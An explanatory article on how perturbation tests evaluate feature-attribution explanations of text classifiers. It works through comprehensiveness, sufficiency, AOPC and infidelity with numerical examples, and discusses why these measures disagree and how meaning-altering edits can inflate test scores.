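# Confounds in testing feature-attribution explanations by changing the input

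## How a perturbation test checks an explanation

A feature-attribution explanation gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score for how much it influenced the output. The usual way to check these scores is a perturbation test, in which someone edits the highest-scoring parts, runs the model again, and measures how much the output changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour.

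The simplest model to test is a text classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier for film reviews, for example, has the labels "positive" and "negative". Before the classifier processes a review, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The invented review "The acting is simply superb" has five tokens, and a classifier might give it a 0.95 probability of being "positive". An attribution for that output might give "superb" a score of 0.60, "simply" 0.15, "acting" 0.10, "is" 0.03 and "The" 0.02. Reading hundreds of scores for a long review is tedious, so people often keep only the top-scored share of the tokens, called the rationale. If the share is 40%, the rationale here is "simply superb".

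### Where the scores come from

An explainer is a method that produces attributions. Leave-one-out explainers remove each token in turn and use the resulting change in the output as that token's score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied erasure to words, phrases and the internal units of a network. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), runs the classifier on many copies of the text with random words missing. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the linear model's weights as scores. Gradient explainers compute how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a token changed very slightly. One of them, integrated gradients, adds up these rates along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. Attention explainers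 use as scores the weights with which a network mixes information from different tokens.

These methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six explainers on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. A user who runs two explainers may well get two different explanations and need a way to choose between them.

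### Why nobody can simply look up the answer

Nobody has the true explanation of how a trained network reaches its outputs, so there is no set of correct explanations to grade an explainer against. Training adjusts a very large number of parameters until the outputs fit the labelled examples, and the developers set none of those parameters with a particular word in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that asking people to judge explanations does not help either, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

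People can judge whether an explanation looks convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg call this plausibility and separate it from faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. An explanation can have either property without the other. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. These words are an implausible reason to class a post as atheist, but the explanation was probably faithful to the classifier, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that picked out theological vocabulary would have looked more plausible but hidden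 the classifier's reliance on header words.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users who see these highlights learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its output. So users' approval and performance are not evidence of faithfulness. Agreement with the words that human annotators marked as evidence is not evidence of faithfulness either, because an explanation also has to account for the model's wrong predictions, and in those cases the annotators' evidence supports a different label from the one the model predicted.

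That leaves the model's behaviour to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that every such measurement is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that the verdict on an explanation can vary across tasks and models. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), most work either defines faithfulness informally, as reflecting the model's actual reasoning, or equates it with the result of a specific test. In practice, then, what "faithful" means in a given paper depends a good deal on the test used.

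### The procedure

An attribution is in effect a claim about which tokens mattered more than others, and the test checks that claim by removing tokens. If the claim is correct, removing the tokens that mattered should change the output, and removing the others should leave it roughly the same.

The experimenter first runs the classifier on the intact text and records the probability of the predicted label. Every later measurement uses the probability of that same label, even if the classifier predicts a different one for an edited text. Next, the experimenter runs the explainer, ranks the tokens by score and takes a chosen share of the highest-ranked ones as the rationale. The experimenter then edits the text using a replacement operator, the rule for what takes the place of a removed token: nothing, a special mask token, a word sampled from a language model, or something else. Hase, Xie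 and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, stress that this rule is part of what the test measures, since it determines which text is compared with the original. Finally, the experimenter runs the classifier on the edited text, subtracts the new probability from the old one, and averages the difference over many texts.

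The same test also applies beyond sentiment and classifiers. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses a deletion test of this design on models that generate text, where the measured quantity can be the log-probability of a generated token instead of the probability of a label.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators have marked the evidence for each label. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens to articles on medical trials of nearly 4,800. Write m(x) for the probability the model gives its predicted label on the text x, and r for the rationale. Then

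comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the drop when the rationale is removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when everything except the rationale is removed, so lower is better. This is easy to get backwards because "high sufficiency" sounds like a good result. Some papers reverse the sign for that reason, so it is worth checking the sign convention before comparing numbers.

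In the invented example, the rationale is "simply superb". Suppose the classifier gives "The acting is" a probability of 0.55 and "simply superb" alone 0.93. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02. Both are good results. Suppose a second explainer had chosen "The" and "is" instead. Removing them leaves "acting simply superb", and if the classifier still returns 0.95, comprehensiveness is zero. "The is" alone might get 0.50, which would make sufficiency 0.45. The second explanation does far worse on both scores.

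Either score can also be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model is more confident in its prediction without the rationale than with the full text, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if the rationale really was the reason for the prediction. Sufficiency is negative when the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the full text. This is less strange, because the rest of a review can contain evidence for the other label.

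Both scores are needed because an explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. If a review praises a film in two separate sentences, a rationale that contains only the first may be enough for a confident "positive", and so do well on sufficiency. But removing that sentence changes almost nothing, because the second is still there. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

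### The area over the perturbation curve

Both formulas need a fixed rationale, which requires a cut-off in the ranking. DeYoung and colleagues set the cut-off for each dataset at the average length of the human annotators' rationales. This is reasonable but still arbitrary, because it is not based on the model's behavior. The alternative is to remove tokens step by step from the top of the ranking and average the drop over all the steps, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

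The measure began with images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, wanted an objective way to compare heat maps, coloured overlays that show which pixels influenced an image classifier. They went down each heat map's ranking and overwrote one small square of the picture at a time with random values, for 100 squares or about 16% of the image, and recorded the classifier's score after each step. The better the ranking, the earlier the score collapses and the larger the area above the falling curve. For a text of N tokens, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, write the measure as

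AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i from 1 to N, of [ m(x) − m(x with the top i tokens edited) ]

Here is the whole calculation for the invented review, with deletion as the edit.

| Step | Token removed | Text that remains | Probability of "positive" | Drop from 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | The acting is simply | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2 | simply | The acting is | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 3 | acting | The is | 0.50 | 0.45 |
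| 4 | is | The | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 5 | The | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The drops add up to 2.10, and dividing by the five steps gives an AOPC of 0.42. Removing the tokens in the reverse order, from "The" to "superb", might produce probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.50. The drops are then 0, 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.45, and their average is 0.10. Both orders end with an empty text, so the last drop is the same, and the difference between 0.42 and 0.10 comes entirely from how early the important word is removed.

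Published versions of the formula differ in small ways that change the numbers. Samek's group counts the untouched input as a step zero with a drop of zero, and so divides by one more than the number of steps, which would turn 0.42 into 0.35. ERASER does the same, but it removes the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens instead of one token at a time, so that long and short documents are comparable. Edin and colleagues also use different names, with "comprehensiveness" for the AOPC in decreasing order of score and "sufficiency" for the AOPC in increasing order. By their definitions, the invented explanation has a comprehensiveness of 0.42 and a sufficiency of 0.10, compared with 0.40 and 0.02 with the fixed two-token rationale. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better under both definitions, but values from one cannot be compared with values from the other.

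The film-review results in ERASER show that comprehensiveness can rank explanation methods differently from agreement with human judgement. DeYoung's team scored the tokens of one sentiment classifier by attention, by gradients and by LIME. Attention agreed best with the words that annotators had marked, at 0.417 on a measure of ranking agreement whose maximum is 1, followed by gradients at 0.385 and LIME at 0.280. On comprehensiveness, in its AOPC form, the order was reversed, with LIME at 0.187, gradients at 0.142 and attention at 0.129, compared with 0.058 for randomly scored tokens. The three methods differed much less on sufficiency, with values between 0.093 and 0.112.

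### The inference behind the test

DeYoung and colleagues remark on how well LIME did on that classifier, but they also call the measurement of faithfulness an open question. As Hase and colleagues describe the expectation behind such tests, the model's confidence should decline if the removed features were truly important. Whoever uses the test reasons in the other direction, inferring from a decline in confidence that the features were important and the explanation was right. Concluding that LIME gave the most faithful account of the classifier depends on this inference, which is sound only if nothing else about the edit could have moved the output as much. Scoring tokens one by one also assumes that each contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption as the basis of this whole family of tests, but say they do not necessarily endorse it.

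The inference can fail in several ways. The edited text may be unlike the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual. The edit may change what the text means, so a different output is correct. The explainer may have chosen its tokens by making the same kind of edit as the test, which gives it an advantage over explainers that work differently. Tokens may affect the output only in combination, or may substitute for one another, so removing one of them shows little. Some models react strongly to the loss of almost any tokens, so even randomly chosen tokens would score well.

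## Deciding what the explanation is supposed to claim

If an attribution gives "superb" a score of 0.60, that score could mean several things. It may mean that the word is necessary, so the classifier's confidence would fall without it. It may mean that the word is sufficient, so confidence would stay high with little else in the text. Or it may be a prediction that deleting "superb" will lower the probability by 0.60. A perturbation test can check any of these claims, but the tester has to choose the claim before designing the test, because each requires different edits and calculations, and an explanation can pass one check and fail another.

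### Needed, enough, or predictive

*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) uses toy sentiment models whose rules anyone can read. One model returns 0.9 for any text that contains "very good". If the text doesn't contain that phrase, the model returns 0.7 if it contains "nice", 0.6 if it contains "good" but not "nice", and 0 otherwise. The model returns 0.9 for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good".

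One correct explanation is the pair "very" and "good", the only words in the rule that produced the output. Another is the set of Shapley values, which average what each word adds to the output over every order of adding the words to an empty text. The values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" outranks "very" because the model falls back on "nice" when "good" is missing.

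Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank these two explanations in opposite orders, though neither explanation is mistaken about the model. With only "very good" in the input, the output is still 0.9, while with only "good" and "nice" it is 0.7, so the first pair does better on sufficiency. Removing "very good" leaves "nice" and an output of 0.7, a drop of 0.2. Removing "good" and "nice" lowers the output to 0, a drop of 0.9, so the second pair does better on comprehensiveness.

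Popular explainers don't guarantee that the features they rank highest are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) tested LIME and SHAP, an explainer that estimates Shapley values, on income and credit data. They searched for altered inputs that changed the prediction, first changing only a top-ranked feature and then changing everything except that feature. The top-ranked features were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On two of the three datasets, changing features outside the top three reversed more predictions than changing any of the top three. This counts against LIME and SHAP only if someone reads their scores as claims about necessity or sufficiency.

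The forecast reading has its own measure, infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. Write x for the input as a list of numbers, φ for the list of attribution scores, f for the model's output, and I for an edit, the list of amounts subtracted from each feature. Then

infidelity = the average, over edits I, of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

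The product I·φ is the change predicted from the scores, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. If tokens are coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, I·φ is the sum of the deleted tokens' scores. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means that every prediction was exact.

In the invented review from the previous section, deleting "superb" lowered the probability by 0.35, but its score predicted a drop of 0.60, so the squared error is 0.0625. Deleting "simply superb" lowered it by 0.40, but the two scores predicted a drop of 0.75, so the squared error is 0.1225. Infidelity over these two edits is the mean of the squared errors, 0.0925. Halving all the scores would reduce it to about 0.0016. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC would not change, because they depend only on how the scores rank the tokens.

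Infidelity also depends on which edits go into the average, so the choice of edits largely determines which explainer does best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best possible attributions are those of a leave-one-out explainer if each edit deletes one token, gradients if the edits are vanishingly small changes to one feature, and Shapley values if the edits delete random groups of tokens with certain probabilities.

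### How two measures can reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness measure into three components: the comparisons (which edited inputs to compare with the original), the assessment (which model responses support the explanation) and the aggregation (how to combine the assessments into one number). They rewrite eight published measures in this form, including these five.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
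|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Edits drawn from a chosen distribution | Squared gap between predicted and actual change; small is good | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, all of one size, replaced | Actual drop paired with the sum of the group's scores | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Rationale removed | Drop in output; large is good | Single comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features edited, in growing numbers | Drop in output; large is good | Mean |
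| Sufficiency | Only the rationale kept | Drop in output; small is good | Single comparison |

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation both relate the size of the attribution scores to the size of the change in the model's output, but halving every score can change infidelity while leaving the correlation the same.

Shanklin's group call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank some pair of explanations in opposite orders. They prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent, using a single model with four features that are each present or absent. With all four present, the output is 20. Removing feature 1 lowers it by 12, feature 2 by 3, feature 3 by 2 and feature 4 by 1. With only two features present, the output is 1 for features 1 and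 2, 7 for 2 and 3, 6 for 3 and 4, and 5 for 1 and 4.

Explanation A gives four features scores of 12, 3, 2 and 1, and explanation B gives them 2, 4, 3 and 1. The edits for infidelity remove one feature at a time, all equally often. A predicts every drop in output exactly, so its infidelity is 0. B is wrong by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 25.5, and A is clearly better. For sufficiency, the rationale is the two highest-scoring features. A's rationale is features 1 and 2, and keeping only those leaves an output of 1, a drop of 19. B's is features 2 and 3, which leave an output of 7, a drop of 13, so B is better. A does worse here because feature 1 has a large effect when the other three features are present but very little when only feature 2 is.

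A third explanation, C, completes the set.

| Explanation | Scores | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations is best on one measure. The model is also not unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

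The proof needs only one example, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice, but they do happen with trained models. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports one for the review sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four explainers, leave-one-out ranked first on sufficiency and LIME ranked last. The two swapped places on a second measure, the smallest share of top-ranked tokens whose removal changes the predicted label.

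### The reasons for refusing a loan

If sound measures can disagree, we need something other than the formulas to choose between them. Shanklin and colleagues look to how the explanation will be used. Their example is the adverse action notice, in which a US lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule (*Interp 9*), the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

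Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to give a refused applicant when a machine-learning model makes the decision. It compares the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, uses a Shapley calculation to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin's group show that this is equivalent to ranking possible notices by a form of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure contains an implicit faithfulness test, and one can examine the choices built into that test.

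They find good grounds for choosing a reference applicant who only just qualifies. A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, so the relevant comparison is with the standard for approval. One of the regulator's example methods compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The notice is also meant to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with someone far above the threshold would make that less clear. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference applicant who only just qualifies, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor.

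The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit utilisation add 4 points to the model's risk score, but only in combination. Delinquency and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5 points. The Shapley calculation gives credit history and utilisation 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or utilisation alone would remove all 4 points. If the utilisation figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

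The choice between "needed" and "enough" matters here too. Correcting delinquency and inquiries removes 5.5 of the 9.5 points, while correcting delinquency and utilisation removes 7, so a notice naming the second pair scores better on comprehensiveness. With every other factor set to the reference value, delinquency and inquiries account for 5.5 points, but delinquency and utilisation for only 3, so the bank's notice scores better on sufficiency. The comprehensiveness result is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to fix. Still, Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend that lenders rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither factor any credit. They also leave the assessment and the aggregation in the bank's implicit test for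 later work, so even this closely regulated case justifies only part of a measure.

### Faulty measures or different questions

Some disagreement does come from bad measures. In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) took the true explanations of a simple model and shuffled a growing share of them among the inputs, so they knew in advance that each set would be less faithful than the last. Only one of three measures worsened steadily as the share grew. One that failed was the prediction gap, the average change in output after random noise alters the top-ranked features. On a spam dataset, the prediction gap with one kind of noise even ranked random scores above a version of integrated gradients. A difference in what the measures are meant to test can hardly explain that result, because random scores contain no information about the model.

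Chan and colleagues used random scores to compare six measures. For each dataset and model, they assembled 8,000 pairs, each with one explanation from a real explainer and one made of random numbers, and counted how often each measure ranked the real one above the random one. For the language model BERT, comprehensiveness did so in 76.7% of pairs on average and sufficiency in 73.6%. The average was only 8.1% for a measure that checks whether deleting the single top token changes the predicted label. Deleting one token rarely changes the label, so most pairs tie. This is good evidence that the single-token measure is too coarse to be useful. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both do well, but they can still contradict each other, as the four-feature model proves.

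The recent evidence on infidelity is harder to interpret. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explainers and 17 measures to models that process scanned documents. They used a version of infidelity that replaces features with noisy reference values, and judged it unsuitable for that setting because it gave almost all the explainers nearly identical scores and did not correlate with the other faithfulness measures. The near-identical scores are a good reason, since a measure that cannot separate explainers does not help anyone choose one. The missing correlation is a weaker reason, because infidelity tests the size of the attribution scores as well as their order. In the same experiments, AOPC, sufficiency and three other measures correlated strongly, so measures that can in principle rank explainers in opposite orders may still mostly agree on a given set of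 models.

The argument that the measures address different questions rests on examples without measurement error. In the toy sentiment model and the four-feature model, every output is known exactly, yet the measures still disagree. Shanklin and colleagues also argue that nobody can judge an explanation's accuracy without knowing what it claims, and a list of scores alone doesn't specify a claim. They conclude that the measures all use the model's behaviour as the standard but test different claims against it. Their framework guarantees the first part of this conclusion because it admits only measures that compare a model's outputs on different inputs. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal computation would reject that standard, and the framework cannot represent this objection.

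When two measures disagree, sometimes one is faulty and sometimes they test different claims, and a tester can often tell which. A measure that can't separate real explanations from random or deliberately spoiled ones is faulty for that model and data, whatever claim it was meant to check. If both measures pass this check and still disagree, the more likely reason is that they test different claims, though the replacement operator can also cause disagreement.

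### What to write down before the test

Camburu and colleagues urge researchers to state what kind of explanation a method is meant to give, so that nobody faults it for not giving another kind. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes this part of its definition of faithfulness, which is relative to a named family of edits and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those edits within that tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for edits of that kind. The definition covers only the forecast reading, but a tester can be equally specific about the other two readings.

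Suppose a website uses a classifier to block abusive posts and wants to show authors which words to change. The relevant claim is that the classifier needs those words. The tester could write: "Deleting the five top-scored tokens lowers the probability of 'abusive' by at least 0.30, on average over 500 blocked posts, and by more than deleting five random tokens." This fixes the claim, the comparisons, the assessment, the aggregation and the threshold for success. The tester should also give a reason for each choice, because the explanation's intended use may justify some choices and leave others arbitrary, as it does for credit notices. If the site instead wanted to show a human moderator only the highlighted words, the claim would be that those words are enough for the classifier, and the tester would need to test sufficiency.

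The tester has to state what the explanation is supposed to claim before seeing the results. A tester who runs infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness on the four-feature model can make any of the three explanations come out best by choosing which metric to report. If a use depends on two claims, the tester should also write down which one takes priority if the results conflict.

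## Are the tokens that matter to a classifier the ones that carry the meaning?

To test whether a classifier needs the words an explanation highlights, a tester can replace them and see whether the prediction changes. A change may be weak evidence for the explanation, because the words a classifier needs are often the words a reader needs too. If "superb" becomes "dreadful", the review expresses a different opinion, and a good classifier should change its prediction no matter how the explainer found the word. The tester therefore has to distinguish whether changing a token alters the meaning for a reader from whether it alters the classifier's prediction.

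### The four combinations

An edit is meaning-altering if it changes how a competent reader would understand the text in a way that bears on the task, and meaning-preserving if it does not. Replacing the director's name in a film review changes a fact, but it is meaning-preserving if the task is to decide whether the review is favourable, because the reader would give the same answer. The same edit would be meaning-altering if the task were to sort reviews by director.

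The table shows each combination for an invented sentiment classifier. During training, the classifier learned to associate one director, Marta Lind, with good reviews, but it did not learn what "not" does.

| Token | Text and edit | Alters the meaning? | Moves the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | "The film is superb": "superb" becomes "dreadful" | Yes | Yes |
| Negation | "The film is not exciting": "not" disappears | Yes | No |
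| Director's name | "Marta Lind directed this one": "Marta Lind" becomes "Paul Horn" | No | Yes |
| Filler word | "The film is simply superb": "simply" disappears | No | No |

A faithful explanation of this classifier gives high scores to "superb" and "Marta Lind". Someone who marked the words that carry the opinion, without running the classifier, would choose "superb" and "not". Both lists include the sentiment word and leave out the filler word, so only "not" and "Marta Lind" can show which kind of list an explainer has produced. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) names these two cases, calling a model obstinate if it keeps its prediction when the meaning changes and fickle if it changes its prediction when the meaning stays the same.

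### Evidence from earlier models

In *Geometry matters*, Datta, Kumar and colleagues (2020) looked for real cases by hand. They sorted film reviews by fragility, a mathematical estimate of how easily a small change to the input would shift the output. Then they used integrated gradients to find high-scoring words in the most and least fragile reviews, and replaced those words. In one fragile review, a small neural network changed its label when they replaced "Kirsten Dunst" with another performer's name. In another, replacing "exciting" with either "boring" or "extraordinary" changed the label.

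At the stable extreme, a review kept its "negative" label after "worst" became "best" and "poorly" became "brilliantly". But it still called the film a turkey and a waste of celluloid, so a reader might also have labelled it negative. A classifier built on BERT still labelled a review "positive" when the edited text called the cast terrible and the writing bad, although the opening praise was still there. These examples come from the extremes, so they don't show how common such cases are, but they do show how hard it can be to tell whether a few new words have changed the meaning of a long text.

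In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a procedure called input reduction, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Questions about a paragraph shrank to an average of 2.3 words, as did questions about a picture. In a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the sentences shrank to an average of 1.5 words. The models usually lost little confidence.

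People could not do the same with the reduced versions. Their score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the picture questions fell from 76% to 41%. Accuracy on sentence pairs labelled "neutral" fell only from 55% to 53%, but it was low to begin with.

One passage described where two American football teams had trained, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The gradient explainer gave "Broncos" the lowest score of any word. When the word was removed, the model gave the same answer with about 90% confidence, even though nobody could tell which team the question was about. Feng and colleagues point out that the low score doesn't show an error in the explainer, since the model really did not need the word.

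The one-word remnants are weaker evidence, because what a model does with "did" alone may not show what it used in the full question. The remnants look nothing like the training data, and nobody had trained the models to be unsure about fragments. When Feng and colleagues trained them to be unsure, the average remnant grew to 5.0, 2.2 and 2.9 words, while accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed.

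A larger deletion gave a similar result. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a BERT model to choose among four answers to a question about a document, then replaced the questions with empty strings. The model kept 64% of its original choices, compared with about 25% expected from random choices. For many of the unchanged predictions, an explanation that gave the question low scores would be faithful, even though it would look absurd to a person.

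In *ShufText*, Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in sentences that several classifiers had labelled correctly. On film-review sentences, a simple convolutional network kept 93% of its predictions and BERT kept 83%. On questions sorted into six types, BERT kept 67%. A reader could often guess the sentiment of a shuffled review too, so an unchanged label is not always a mistake. When Taware and colleagues added shuffled sentences to the training data as a separate class, BERT recognised 98% of the shuffled review sentences. So BERT could detect word order, but training on sentiment labels alone had not made its predictions depend on it much.

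Challenge sets and contrast sets avoid most of this damage to the text. A challenge set collects examples built around a known difficulty. As Datta and colleagues recount, Jia and Liang (2017) inserted sentences that left the correct answer unchanged, and question-answering models did worse. Glockner and colleagues (2018) swapped single words in training sentences, and models failed many simple inferences. People build a contrast set by making minimal edits to existing test examples, usually so that the correct label changes. They then check whether the model's label changes too. The edited text is still fluent, so a failure is harder to blame on strange input, but the editing takes a great deal of manual work.

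### What recent studies find

These models are small and old by current standards, but the output of recent models doesn't always follow the meaning of the input either. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave programming problems to six models that were among the best in mid-2025, and ran their code on each problem's original tests. When they deleted most of the description (90%, by their count), the code still passed in 85% of cases. They also changed the task, for example from "max" to "min". Code that followed the new wording should fail the old tests, but only 54% of the solutions did. That figure probably overstates how often the models followed the new wording, because code can fail for other reasons, and it also failed on about 8 to 15% of the unedited problems.

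Much of this depended on the function name in the starter code. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with a neutral word, the median pass rate on the heavily cut descriptions fell to 65%. A reader who has the full description doesn't need the name, but it is reasonable to use it when most of the description is gone and few other clues are left.

Average accuracy can hide fickleness. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes tests on multiple-choice science questions in which swapping easily confused words barely changed any model's accuracy. About fifty of each model's answers still changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) also found that predictions on logic problems changed while accuracy stayed stable, including a larger reasoning model's predictions on a hard dataset. According to Tran, *Brittlebench* (2026) found that a single meaning-preserving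 edit reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. A tester should therefore record the change for each text as well as compare averages.

The changes also differ from model to model. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how much irrelevant added text helped or hurt each model on each question. The average correlation between models was 0.00 on both datasets for which the paper reports it. A list of meaningful words is the same for every model, so it could not predict these differences.

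Recent results on shuffling are harder to interpret. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to answer competition mathematics problems using chains of reasoning whose words were in random order. They kept 62 to 90% accuracy, compared with at most 3% when random words replaced the originals, so word order mattered much less than the words themselves. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that language models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to restore its order. A model that keeps its prediction on shuffled text may therefore have recovered the meaning, so shuffling is no longer a reliable way to show that a model ignores meaning.

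Training data can make a classifier depend on tokens that don't carry the relevant meaning. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, trained simple classifiers to read the sentiment of product reviews from a language model's internal activations. Negative and positive reviews use words like "I" and "my" about equally often, but Klein selected training reviews so that 90% of the negative ones and 10% of the positive ones used them. For one of the two language models tested, adding or removing a first-person reference then moved the most accurate classifiers' sentiment scores by 11 to 22% of the distance between the two classes. With balanced training data, the systematic shift mostly disappeared.

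### Do explanations that match human rationales score better?

If the tokens that carry the meaning were usually the ones a classifier relies on, explanations that overlap with human rationales should also do well on perturbation tests. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) checked this on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people marked the words that justify each label. For GPT-2, DeepSeek-7B and Mistral-7B, they took the top 20% of tokens according to attention and gradients. They measured each example's overlap with the human rationale as the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. The perturbation test score was the share of 50 random token sets of the same size that the explanation beat.

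The six correlations between overlap and score ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, each computed from 351 to 493 examples. On this evidence, an explanation's agreement with people barely predicts its score.

These results do not show that the true correlation is zero. With about 400 examples, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is 0.14 or larger, and would miss a true correlation of 0.05 about five times in six. The largest of the six values, 0.033 from 370 examples, has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.13. All six values come from one dataset. In a separate check with the standard prompt, GPT-2 labelled only 31% of e-SNLI pairs correctly, no better than guessing among three labels. There is little reason to expect a model that performs at chance to depend on the words people consider decisive.

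Individual explanations can still be both implausible and unfaithful. For a review that called a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient explainer for another model, Llama 3.1, selected the word "a", which did no better than any of the random sets.

### How meaning inflates a test score

An explainer can do well on a test with almost no information about the model. In a constructed example, a tester edits equal numbers of high-scored and low-scored tokens and counts how often the predicted label flips. The explainer tends to give high scores to meaningful words, so 80% of the edits to high-scored tokens change the meaning, compared with 20% of the edits to low-scored tokens.

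| Kind of edit | Share of edits to high-scored tokens | Flip rate, high-scored | Share of edits to low-scored tokens | Flip rate, low-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning-altering | 80% | 60% | 20% | 58% |
| Meaning-preserving | 20% | 6% | 80% | 5% |
| All edits | 100% | 49.2% | 100% | 15.6% |

The totals are weighted averages:

high-scored: 0.80 × 60 + 0.20 × 6 = 49.2

low-scored: 0.20 × 58 + 0.80 × 5 = 15.6

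Edits to high-scored tokens flip the label more than three times as often as edits to low-scored tokens, but they also alter the meaning more often, so the gap overstates the support for the explainer. Among edits that alter the meaning, and among those that don't, a high score raises the flip rate by only one or two percentage points. If 80% of the edits to low-scored tokens had altered the meaning, as with high-scored tokens, their flip rate would have been 0.80 × 58 + 0.20 × 5 = 47.4%. The mix of edits therefore accounts for 31.8 of the 33.6 points between the groups, and the attribution scores account for only 1.8.

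An explainer could get these results without using the classifier, for example by selecting words from a sentiment dictionary or words that a person has highlighted. The raw test cannot distinguish such an explainer from one that uses the classifier. Deletion has the same weakness as replacement, since removing "superb" or "not" from a review may change the opinion it expresses.

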